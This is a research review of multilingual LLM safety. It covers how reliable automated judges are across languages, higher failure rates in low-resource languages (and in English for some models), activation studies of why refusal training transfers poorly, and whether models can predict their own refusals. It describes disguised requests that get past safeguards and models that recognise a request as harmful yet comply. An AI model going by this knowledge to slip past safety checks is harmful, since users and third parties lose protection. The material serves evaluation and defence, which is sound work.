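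*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, a study by government AI safety institutes, includes the most thorough human check of an automated judge. The judge disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in English, Swahili, Malay and Cantonese. A judge can therefore be less reliable in a high-resource language than in a low-resource one. Its most common error was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. That error lowers the measured failure rate, so a study relying on such a judge could miss part of a real gap. The institutes used the human grades for their published results, in which every language was within about 10 to 15% of English.

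Judges are more consistent about some harms than others. For *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) translated English answers into five languages and gave every version to six judges. Since only the language changed, a perfect judge would have given all six versions of an answer the same verdict. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. For verdicts on whether an answer was safe, alpha ranged across judges from 0.37 to 0.80 for violence and other overt harms. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.58 for advice in regulated fields such as finance and for automated decisions about people (one judge called every answer safe, so its alpha was undefined). The judge with an alpha of 0.09 gave matching verdicts 98.7% of the time, because it called almost everything safe.

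The most pessimistic figure comes from *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025), which tested five judges in 25 languages and found an average kappa of about 0.3, with worse results in low-resource languages. Larger models and models trained on more languages were not reliably better. However, the tasks were general ones, such as answering questions and summarising, and the judges saw only correct reference answers. A good judge would approve nearly all of them, and kappa is hardest to interpret when nearly all verdicts are the same. On one task, GPT-3.5 was right 97.7% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.14. Safety judges have done better in direct checks. For *IndicSafe* (2026), bilingual reviewers audited GPT-4o's verdicts on answers in South Asian languages, and kappa was about 0.64.

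How a study counts invalid answers can change the measured failure rate more than its choice of judge does. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) had GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 grade the same MultiJail answers from Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024. In English, GPT-4o marked 9 of 314 answers unsafe, or about 3%. In Swahili, it marked 129 of 311 unsafe and another 94 invalid. The Swahili failure rate is 41% of all answers, or 59% of the valid ones. Claude's grades give 42% and 55%. Switching judges changes the Swahili rate by a few points, while excluding invalid answers raises it by 12 to 18 points. On any of these figures, the model is far less safe in Swahili than in English.

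Another way to test a judge is to translate the answers into English and grade them again. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which compared the drawbacks of safety training across six languages, did this for every answer and concluded that grading in the original language had not caused the differences. Many studies don't check their judges this way. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges across several languages or in low-resource ones, and found that they commonly relied on a single judge.

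### Models that are least safe in English

In 22 of the 61 configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested, English had the highest failure rate of all ten languages. If every language were equally safe, English would have the highest rate by chance in about 6. The 22 were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all 4 DeepSeek configurations and 2 of the 5 Claude configurations. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali, its safest language. For Grok versions that do not reason before answering, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. OpenAI's models usually followed the more familiar pattern of failing most often in Swahili or Javanese.

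The 22 configurations cover only 16 models, and configurations of the same model behave much alike. When only one configuration per model is counted, English was the least safe language for 6 of the 16. The evidence is also much stronger for Grok than for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's overall failure rate was only about 3%, so small differences decide which of its languages is least safe.

Grok might have seemed safer in Bengali only because it didn't understand the requests. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini look for signs of incomprehension in Grok's answers, such as a request for a translation or an unrelated reply. It found them in about 2.2% of answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. With those answers removed, the failure rate was still highest in English, at 22.3%, compared with 16.1% in Javanese, 15.0% in Swahili and 12.5% in Bengali. The researchers also read 300 pairs of requests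 and answers from configurations that were least safe in English. The English answers were detailed and compliant, while those in low-resource languages were short refusals.

The check would miss cases where a model understood a request but lacked the skill to answer it well, because GPT-4.1 mini counted any answer that engaged with the request as a sign of understanding. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* left its copyright requests out of the results for this reason. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced song lyrics in English but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so it would have appeared less likely to violate copyright in Yoruba. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* found a similar effect with requests designed to get past safeguards. Llama refused 28.9% of them in English and 56.7% in Bengali, although it refused direct requests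 less often in Bengali than in English. The answers it did give scored 51 out of 100 for harmfulness outside English and 73 in English. The researchers concluded that the model was worse at following these long, elaborate requests in other languages, not that it was safer. They had also capped the length of answers, which cut off more of the non-English ones and may have lowered their scores. Lack of skill is a weaker explanation for Grok's brief refusals.

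The reversal also appeared on XSafety, where English was the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations. However, eight of Grok's configurations no longer showed the reversal and eight of OpenAI's now did, so it depends on the requests as well as the model. *How I Aligned Your Model* found the same dependence in open models. Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful answers to 13.0% of one set of requests in English and 5.3% in translation, and was also slightly worse in English on a second set. Gemma 4 31B was worse in English on the first set (6.5% against 4.2%) but better on the second (0.8% against 3.2%). Olmo 3.1 32B gave no harmful answers in English on the first set, but 13.7% in translation. The kind of harm can matter too. In the government institutes' tests, both models protected privacy less well in English than in several other languages.

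The reversal has no established explanation. People wrote the requests in English, so they may simply work better in English. Zhang and colleagues reply that this should affect all models alike, whereas the reversal is concentrated in certain families. Their reply is not decisive, because models may differ in what limits their harmful answers. A model with strong English safety training might be most harmful in a language that the training did not reach, while one with little safety training might be limited mainly by its skill in the language, and so be most harmful in English. Little safety training could explain the reversal in Grok, but not in DeepSeek, which was among the safest models in the study.

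Measurement error is too small to explain the largest gaps. Llama 3 8B's Swahili failure rate was more than ten times its English rate under both judges, and Azime and colleagues found large gaps in African languages after native speakers had corrected the requests. A difference of two or three points from one machine-translated test and one unchecked judge could disappear or reverse with better measurement.

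The general rule that fewer resources mean less safety has weaker support. In its favor, 44% of requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder to handle safely than in English by more than the language-wide difference, compared with 17 to 27% in the other seven languages. But Bengali was Grok's safest language, even though it has far less text on the web than English. A company that plans to offer a model in Bengali has to test that model in Bengali, because it can't infer the size of the gap, or even its direction, from how much Bengali text is available.

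## Why does safety training in English fail to carry over?

A model uses the same weights in every language, so teaching it to refuse harmful requests in English could also teach it to refuse them in other languages. This happens to some extent. Aziz and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 2 9B refused 97.9% of harmful requests in English, 95.3% in Dutch and 86.2% in Swahili, but only 54.9% in Burmese. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused 92.7% in English but only 9.8% in Amharic. An explanation has to account for why refusal carries over well to some languages and poorly to others.

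### Causes in training

Researchers most often attribute this failure to a lack of pre-training text in other languages. A model must recognize the intent of a harmful request before it can refuse it, and it learns to do so mostly in pre-training. According to the review by Lemofouet and colleagues, Shen and colleagues found in 2024 that safety training mainly helped in languages with plenty of pre-training text. *LSR* (2026), a safety test in West African languages, cites earlier research in which reinforcement learning from human feedback cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones.

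Scarce text also affects how a model reads. A model first splits text into tokens, which are often whole words in well-covered languages and small fragments in others. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) found that when the same requests were translated, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B needed 1.07 tokens in Mandarin and 8.19 in Telugu for each word of the English original. The model then has to work out the meaning from many more pieces, and Lemofouet and colleagues link this fragmentation to less reliable refusal.

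Another cause is the shortage of preference data from native speakers. Yong and colleagues note that most existing safety data is in English or Chinese. Developers can translate it, but bulk translation is a poor substitute. In a Hindi study described in a review by Lemofouet and colleagues, 40,000 translated examples filtered for quality worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Adding a language later can also weaken safety training that had worked. In one experiment the review describes, this happened even though the new text was harmless.

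Researchers have done little to expose these weaknesses. Yong and colleagues counted 6 English-only safety papers in 2020 and 1 that covered any other language. In 2024 they counted 118 and 35, so research on other languages grew quickly, but the gap widened from 5 papers to 83. Most other languages also appear only in large comparisons. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in a single paper that covered about 30 languages, which leaves little room to investigate why a model fails in Afrikaans. The survey missed some work because it covered only one family of conferences and searched abstracts for the words "safe" and "safety". Developers are unlikely to fix a weakness that nobody has measured, though a lack of research doesn't make a model unsafe by itself.

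These causes make weak transfer likely but don't show where it fails, and some safety training does transfer well. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) found that training models in English to produce less toxic text also reduced toxicity in other languages. The effect transferred best between languages in which the model could match sentences with their translations, which suggests that English training affects another language through internal representations the two share. Yong and colleagues leave open the question of why this training transfers and refusal training does not. The choice of languages may be part of the answer, since the toxicity study covered only high- and medium-resource languages, and refusal also holds up fairly well in most of those.

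### Refusal in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues tried to find out where the transfer fails. They gave three open models 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages, using machine translations of the same English originals. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
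| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

Llama was an exception to the averages in Japanese, a high-resource language, where it refused only 57.0% of harmful requests. The models also refused more harmless requests in low-resource languages, about 10% compared with about 1% in high-resource ones. Yoruba accounts for much of that increase. In Yoruba, Qwen refused harmful requests only slightly more often than harmless ones (43.5% compared with 39.8%).

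GPT-4o mini judged which responses were refusals. When people checked 600 of its verdicts in the low-resource languages, they agreed with 92.5%. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, only GPT-4o mini had counted the response as a refusal, so the true refusal rates in these languages are probably a little lower than the table shows.

A low refusal rate could come from a recognition failure or an action failure. To tell them apart, the researchers computed a harmfulness direction for each model, using only requests in the ten high-resource languages. Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, but the calculation works the same way with two. Suppose that the harmful requests average (5, 3) and the harmless ones (2, −1). The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so dividing by the length gives the direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The harmfulness score of a new request $x$ with activations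 $h(x)$ is

$$s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$$

A request with activations (4, 2) would score $4 \times 0.6 + 2 \times 0.8 = 4$.

The researchers then scored the requests in the other 13 languages, none of which had contributed to the direction. They measured the separation with AUC, short for area under the curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one:

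$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{harmful}}) > s(x_{\text{harmless}})\big)$$

An AUC of 1 means every harmful request scores above every harmless one, and 0.5 means the scores are no better than chance. Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, and even the lowest values were far above chance. Several languages had a high AUC but a low refusal rate.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change if they all fall by the same amount. In all three models, harmful requests did score lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. These invented scores show how a model that refuses any request scoring above 5 could keep the order mostly right and still fail to refuse harmful requests.

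| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9, 8, 7, 6 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 4 of 4 |
| Swahili | 6, 4, 3, 1 | 2, 0, −1, −1 | 1 of 4 |

The harmful request scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairings of a harmful Swahili request with a harmless one, for an AUC of 0.94. Yet the model refuses only one of the four harmful requests. With a threshold of 2.5 for Swahili, it would refuse three of them and still answer every harmless one. A real model has no single built-in threshold, but a higher score generally makes refusal more likely.

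The most striking case is Qwen in Amharic, where it refused 4.4% of the harmful requests. The researchers trained a simple classifier on Qwen's activations and gave it 32 harmful and 32 harmless Amharic examples. The classifier labelled 83.6% of the harmful requests as harmful. Qwen's activations therefore contained the information needed to catch most of these requests, but Qwen made almost no use of it.

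When the researchers changed the direction's strength inside the models, refusal rates also changed, and low-resource languages needed a larger increase than high-resource ones before refusal peaked. Aziz and colleagues concluded that most of these failures are action failures, and they based a repair on that conclusion. They don't claim this explains every case, since the models still answered some requests after the change.

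### Harmless requests that look harmful

The diagnosis depends on whether the direction tracks harm or some other difference between the two sets of requests. Aziz and colleagues took their harmless requests from a general collection of everyday instructions, which have little in common with requests for help with a crime. Using a similar pair of sets, Balani and Panda found that length alone separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.69.

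They therefore repeated the test with XSTest, a set of 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that resemble them. For example, a question about how to kill a frozen computer program is harmless but worded like one about how to kill a person. They trained a classifier on a model's activations for English requests and applied it to nine other languages without further training. The table shows the AUC for some of those languages in Qwen2.5 7B and in Aya Expanse 8B, a model built for many languages.

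| Language | Unrelated harmless requests, Qwen | Similar harmless requests, Qwen | Similar harmless requests, Aya |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

When Balani and Panda compare harmful requests with unrelated harmless ones, their result matches that of Aziz and colleagues. But if the harmless requests resemble the harmful ones, the separation between the two remains in French and almost disappears in Amharic. Balani and Panda argue that the representation of harm itself gets weaker in low-resource languages, and that the easier test with unrelated requests had hidden this.

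Translation could explain some of the drop. The researchers used a small translation model, and one wrong word can remove the difference between killing a program and killing a person. They checked quality by translating the requests back into English and comparing the characters with those of the original. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored almost the same, but in Qwen the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. This is fairly good evidence against a general translation problem. Some distinctions could still have been lost, because a back-translation can match most of the original's characters and get the crucial word wrong.

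Tokenization may also explain some of the difference. Languages that needed more tokens per word tended to have larger drops, and after the researchers accounted for this, the effect of resource level was no longer statistically significant. But in Qwen, Hindi needed slightly more tokens per word than Amharic and had a much smaller drop. Nine languages are too few to separate these possible causes.

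The experiment also tests whether a boundary learned from English works in Amharic, which is a narrower question than whether the model represents harm in Amharic. A classifier trained on Amharic requests might find a better boundary, but the study didn't try this.

The result weakens the claim that models recognise harm in low-resource languages as well as they do in English, but it does much less to explain why a model answers blatant requests. Most of the harmful requests in the 23-language study were explicit, and a model doesn't need fine distinctions to refuse those. Qwen answered nearly all of the explicit Amharic requests, even though its activations distinguished them from everyday instructions. It is less clear whether that signal amounts to recognising harm, because it could reflect a request's topic, such as weapons, without reflecting the user's intent to hurt someone. The easy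 test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Weak connections to English

An older explanation is that the problem lies in the representation from the start. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), who are not the XSafety group, studied 14 languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They used the same difference of averages but called the result a refusal direction. This direction was nearly the same in every language, and changing it in one language changed refusal in the others. But harmful and harmless requests formed less distinct clusters outside English, and the researchers concluded that this poor separation is a key reason why models fail in other languages.

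Their measurements only partly support that conclusion. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each request's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. Scores run from −1 to 1, and higher means cleaner separation. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. If poor separation caused the failures, Llama should have been least safe in German, but it answered 3.5% of harmful requests in German and 82.9% in Yoruba. Qwen2.5 7B showed the same mismatch. Gemma was the only model in which Yoruba had both the worst separation and the most harmful answers.

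*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* repeated the analysis on the larger Qwen2.5 14B with three more languages and found that separation followed safety more closely.

| Language | Silhouette score | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | 61.5% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% |

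Belarusian behaved much more like English than Tajik or Bashkir did. It is closely related to Russian, which may help, although the study didn't test this. Directions computed from Tajik or Bashkir had no reliable effect on refusal in any language, including their own.

The most direct challenge to Aziz and colleagues comes from Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful requests and also wrote versions adapted to local culture. For each language the researchers took the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, $r_{\text{language}}$, and calculated how much of the English difference it retained:

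$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{language}}}{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{English}}}$$

This is the gap between the average harmful and harmless scores in that language, divided by the same gap in English. In the invented example above, the English averages are 7.5 and 0.5, a gap of 7. The Swahili averages are 3.5 and 0, a gap of 3.5, so Swahili retains 50% of the English signal.

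The real figures were much lower. Almost every combination of language and model retained less than 10%, and several were negative. Swahili in Llama was the exception, at about 27%. Oppong and colleagues concluded that English safety training doesn't reliably reach these languages, and that their evidence counts against a single representation of harm shared by all languages.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

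A low retained share and a high AUC can both be true of the same model, because they measure different things. The retained share depends only on the gap between the averages, while AUC also depends on how widely the scores vary. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ and their averages differ by $d$, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

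where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that a language retains 10% of the English gap of 7, so $d$ is 0.7. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the AUC would be 0.95, and the model would have a small but very consistent signal. With a standard deviation of 1, it would be 0.69.

The negative figures are harder to reconcile. Oppong and colleagues report −7.4% for literal translations into Amharic in Llama and −1.1% for Swahili in Qwen. A negative share means harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones, which would normally put the AUC below 0.5. But Aziz and colleagues tested the same two models in the same two languages and found separation between harmful and harmless requests far above chance, so at least one of the studies must be measuring something other than harm.

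The choice of layer may account for some of the disagreement. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* found that the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one at layer 30, where the English signal was most useful, but that the two matched better around layers 35 to 40. The Tajik direction matched the English one best around layers 20 to 25. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) also found that signals of harm and harmlessness can peak at different depths depending on the language and model. Oppong and colleagues took their main results from layer 16 in every model, so they may have missed a signal at other layers. However, Aziz and colleagues found good separation in Qwen at layer 15, so layer choice is unlikely to explain the negative figure for Swahili in Qwen.

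The harmless texts are a more likely cause. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same harmless requests in every language. Oppong and colleagues took theirs from a safety dataset for English, a collection of English–Twi translations for Twi, and collections of instructions for the other three languages. Each language's difference therefore reflects the topic, length and format of its harmless texts as well as harm. For example, if the English harmless texts were short questions and the Hausa ones were long instructions, the two differences could point in different directions even if the model represented harm identically in both languages.

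The same problem affects another finding. Within each language, the literal and the culturally adapted requests differed from the harmless average in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996 (1 means the same direction). The researchers take this as a sign that models encode the concepts without connecting them to refusal. But both calculations subtract the same harmless average, and the adapted requests are rewordings of the literal ones, so the results would be similar in any case.

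Oppong and colleagues also estimated that the models had only about a 1% chance of producing one of a set of standard refusal phrases, but they give no English figure for comparison, and a model can refuse in other words. They present Mistral's Swahili response to a request for help selling stolen goods as proof that the model understood and complied, but according to the note beside that example, Mistral had "limited understanding" of the request. Native speakers found repeated text, invented content and switches to other languages in many responses, so some of these failures may have little to do with safety training.

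Despite these differences, the two groups reach similar conclusions about what goes wrong. Oppong and colleagues describe models that encode a harmful concept but don't connect it to refusal, which is close to what Aziz and colleagues call an action failure. They disagree mainly about how much of the harm signal seen in English remains in other languages. Most plausibly, safety training links the model's representation of harm to refusal, and requests in low-resource languages activate that representation more weakly. A somewhat weaker signal still separates harmful from harmless requests but is often too weak to trigger a refusal. If the signal is much weaker, the model can no longer tell harmful requests from similar harmless ones, so it fails to recognize the harm.

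On this reading, recognition failure and action failure can come from the same weakness, and the balance between them will differ by language and model. After the repair, the researchers' classifier had labelled as harmless 93.7% of the harmful requests that Gemma still answered. For Qwen the figure was 32.2%, and it answered the rest even though the classifier had labelled them harmful. Weak recognition therefore explains most of Gemma's remaining failures but not most of Qwen's. In Qwen, something else must also keep the signal from leading to a refusal.

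This reading is still tentative. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They found a weak signal alongside a lack of refusal, but did not show that one causes the other. Aziz and colleagues have stronger evidence because they changed the direction and observed the effect on refusal, though this doesn't prove that the model normally relies on that direction in Amharic. A better test would learn one direction from similar harmful and harmless requests written by native speakers and another from English requests, then check whether changing each one affects refusal.

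These studies also used small open models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, most of them released in 2024. Larger commercial models have much smaller safety gaps between English and other languages. They may represent low-resource languages better, or their developers may have trained them to refuse in more languages. Outside researchers can't tell which, because the developers' services don't give them access to the models' activations.

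## Can a model tell that its own safety is weaker in another language?

A language model asked whether it is less safe in Hausa than in English could draw on three abilities. General knowledge lets it repeat published findings, such as that language models tend to be less safe in languages with little training text. Self-prediction is forecasting whether it would refuse a particular request in Hausa. Self-review is judging its own answer after giving it. A model could be good at one of these and bad at the others.

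There is a simple argument that a model will not notice this weakness. It learns about language models mainly from text that people wrote before it existed. It has no record of past conversations to check for failures in Hausa, for example. When it reviews an answer in Hausa, it relies on the same grasp of the language that may have failed when it read the request. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* makes a similar point about automated moderation, which, like safe answering, depends on recognising harm in the language of the input.

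A model can still make a reasonable guess from older text. A recent model's pre-training text probably includes the 2023 studies, so it can repeat their conclusions, but those conclusions describe other models. It would be true of both GPT-5.6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B that they are less safe in African languages, although the gap is tiny for the first and very large for the second. The same claim about Bengali would be false for Grok, which was safest in that language in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. A chatbot with web search might find tests of its own version, if anyone has published them, but any user could find the same results.

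### Predicting a refusal

A model might be able to predict its own answers without this record by running part of the process that would produce them, much as a person can often say how they would answer a question they have never heard before. *Looking Inward* (2024) tested this by training models to predict their own behaviour. The models predicted some features of their short answers better than a second model trained on the same data did. They failed to predict features of longer answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

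Accurate prediction doesn't prove self-knowledge either, because another model may predict the behaviour just as well. In one of the experiments, Llama 70B predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether hints or follow-up questions would sway its answers. GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama's behaviour, scored 76.5%. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) similarly tested whether the statements 21 open models made about language matched their own internal probabilities better than a near-identical model would have predicted, and concluded that they did not.

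A refusal normally shows in the first sentence of a response, so it should be one of the easier things for a model to predict. But the four models Gondil tested predicted easy cases much better than hard ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted correctly for 98.8% of the requests it almost always answered and 77.8% of those it refused 20 to 40% of the time.

Accuracy also depends on how readily a model predicts refusal, so Gondil used a measure that separates the two. Let $H$ be the share of refused requests for which the model had predicted a refusal, and $F$ the share of answered requests for which it had also predicted one. Sensitivity is then

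$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A model with an $H$ of 95% and an $F$ of 5% has a sensitivity of about 3.3, and a model that guesses has 0. The four models scored 2.4 to 3.5 overall. GPT-5.2 scored only 0.51 on requests that it usually answered but sometimes refused. A model would get about the same score by predicting refusal for 60% of the requests it refuses and 40% of those it answers.

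Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted a refusal 60 times and wrongly predicted an answer only 3 times, so an operator who relied on those predictions would think the model safer than it was. In some models, stated confidence gave little warning of an error. GPT-5.2, for example, reported full confidence in 80% of its wrong predictions.

There are two reasons to expect worse predictions in low-resource languages. First, the models that Aziz and colleagues tested refused fewer than half of harmful requests in these languages on average. More requests may therefore get a refusal on some tries and an answer on others, which makes the outcome hard to predict, although a model that always refused some requests and always answered the rest could have the same average. Second, models give more garbled or irrelevant responses in these languages, and these are neither refusals nor proper answers. Results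 can depend heavily on how researchers classify such ambiguous responses. When Gondil stopped counting partial refusals as refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have compared a model's predicted refusals with its actual refusals in different languages. Researchers could do this by following Gondil's procedure with the same harmful requests in English and Yoruba. Here are invented results for 100 requests in each language.

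| | English | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted a refusal and refused | 88 | 40 |
| Predicted a refusal but answered | 4 | 45 |
| Predicted an answer but refused | 2 | 3 |
| Predicted an answer and answered | 6 | 12 |

The model expects to refuse 92 requests in English and 85 in Yoruba, a gap of 7 percentage points. It actually refuses 90 and 43, a gap of 47. If $R$ is the actual refusal rate and $P$ the predicted one, the part of the gap that the model fails to foresee is

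$$(R_{\text{English}} - R_{\text{Yoruba}}) - (P_{\text{English}} - P_{\text{Yoruba}}) = 47 - 7 = 40 \text{ points}$$

A model could get this figure down to zero without any self-knowledge. Given the information that safety is weaker in Yoruba, it could predict fewer refusals in that language and guess at random which requests it would refuse. Researchers would also have to check whether it could predict which Yoruba requests it would refuse, and whether it did so more accurately than another model given the same information.

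Researchers would need to ask the model in both English and Yoruba how it will respond to a request, since it might misunderstand the question as well as the request. Native speakers would have to check the translations and sort the responses into refusals, answers and failures to engage. The test should include harmless requests, because a model can also fail to predict that it will refuse them. It should repeat every request several times, because a model that refuses at random half the time can't predict any single response well, even if its estimate of its overall refusal rate is accurate.

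### Confidence in other languages

The nearest existing evidence comes from calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error is the average difference, weighted by the size of the groups:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert$$

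Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. If a model is 90% confident in every answer but only 60% of them are correct, its error is 30 percentage points.

*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found larger errors in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones in four sets of results. In one set, the calibration error was 27.1 points in low-resource languages, where accuracy was 35.1%, and 16.7 points in high-resource languages, where accuracy was 54.9%. In another, confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones in low-resource languages (AUC 0.51).

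Calibration error doesn't show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found overconfidence. Training models to follow instructions raised their confidence in low-resource languages that the training had not included, without making them more accurate. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) is a partial exception. When models rated how difficult texts were to read, their stated confidence averaged 0.81 for English texts and 0.77 for texts in other languages, and the researchers suggest that the models may have been too cautious outside English. But even on Greek textbooks, where the ratings were poor, confidence rarely fell below 7 on a scale of 1 to 9.

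*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that the confidence models expressed in words persistently differed from the confidence implied by their output probabilities.

These problems matter for Gondil's proposed safeguard of trusting a model's prediction only when the model is very confident and sending the rest to a person. In English this worked well for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose most confident predictions covered 85.4% of cases and were right 98.3% of the time. In *XDecideBench*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested whether a confidence threshold set in English still works in other languages, using models that return a probability for each of a fixed list of answers. For the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, they chose thresholds meant to allow 5% errors. In the high-resource languages German and French, 7.8 to 12.4% of the accepted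 answers were wrong. For one model, the average error rate reached 22.4% across Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu.

On their other task, sorting users' commands by purpose, error rates mostly stayed near the target, but the models accepted fewer answers. One model, Jev, accepted 46.8% of its answers in English and 10.8% in Swahili. An operator who uses a threshold set in English could therefore get more errors in another language, or a system that hands most cases to a person. The operator would need to set the threshold separately for each language. Neither task involved harmful requests.

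Some self-knowledge carries over between languages. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) trained a small Qwen model, using English questions, to report more accurately whether it knew an answer. Its reports also improved in Chinese, Korean and Spanish. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) found that models' internal signals for questions they could and couldn't answer differed between languages in a regular way, so researchers could transfer the distinction from one language to another without retraining. A model's inability to recognize its weaknesses in another language is therefore not necessarily permanent. However, knowing whether it can answer a factual question is different from knowing whether it will refuse a harmful one, and the Qwen experiment only covered languages with at least a fair amount of text.

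### Judging a request and answering it anyway

Models often classify a request as harmful and then answer it, which is the strongest reply to the argument that they cannot see their own safety weaknesses. A model reviewing its own answers could then use information that it has but does not act on. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a safeguard called SAGE, gave five open models 500 harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards. Each model had to judge whether the requests were harmful and, separately, respond to them.

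| Model | Recognised as harmful | Handled safely | Recognised but answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 53% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 35% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% | 8% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 21% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 37% | 62.6% |

The larger Llama model recognised far more of the requests than the smaller one but handled fewer of them safely, possibly because it was better at carrying out the disguised task. Asking Gemma and Qwen to judge a request rather than answer it roughly doubled the share of harmful words among the words that most influenced the output.

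This test has no harmless requests, so a model that called everything harmful would have scored 100% for recognition. The disguises also make the gap larger than in ordinary use. The smaller Llama, the smaller Qwen and Gemma failed to refuse at most 13% of undisguised English requests from two standard sets, so cases where a model recognises harm in such a request and answers anyway must be uncommon. They could happen more often in Amharic or Yoruba, where models answer many undisguised requests.

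*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested commercial models on BELLS, a set of harmless, borderline and harmful requests, some disguised. It calls a model metacognitively coherent if its behaviour matches its own judgement, so that it declines requests it classifies as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was incoherent on about 30% of requests and Mistral Large on more than 50%.

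The paper's abstract describes these as harmful requests that the models recognised and still answered, but the count also includes requests that a model classified as harmless and then refused. The share that models recognised as harmful and answered must therefore be smaller. Borderline requests also make the figure harder to interpret, because a model can reasonably classify a question as harmful and still give a careful, safe answer.

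BELLS includes the harmless requests that Ding and colleagues left out. GPT-4 flagged about 87% of the harmful requests, whether disguised or not, and only 1.5% of the harmless ones, so it was not calling everything harmful. (GPT-4 also helped to label the test set, which may have raised its score.) Mistral Large also flagged 87% of the undisguised harmful requests, but it caught only 64.4% of the disguised ones and wrongly flagged 10.6% of the harmless ones. (The paper's main table appears to have the headings for disguised and undisguised requests swapped, judging by the paper's separate results for undisguised requests.) A model that often ignores its own judgement may therefore also have less reliable judgement.

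Neither study compared languages. Given the internal signals described in the previous section, some models might plausibly classify an Amharic request as harmful if asked, even though they answer it. But a signal that researchers can extract from a model's activations may not affect how the model classifies the request. To test this, researchers would need to ask models to classify harmful and harmless requests in each language, then compare the classifications with the models' responses to the same requests.

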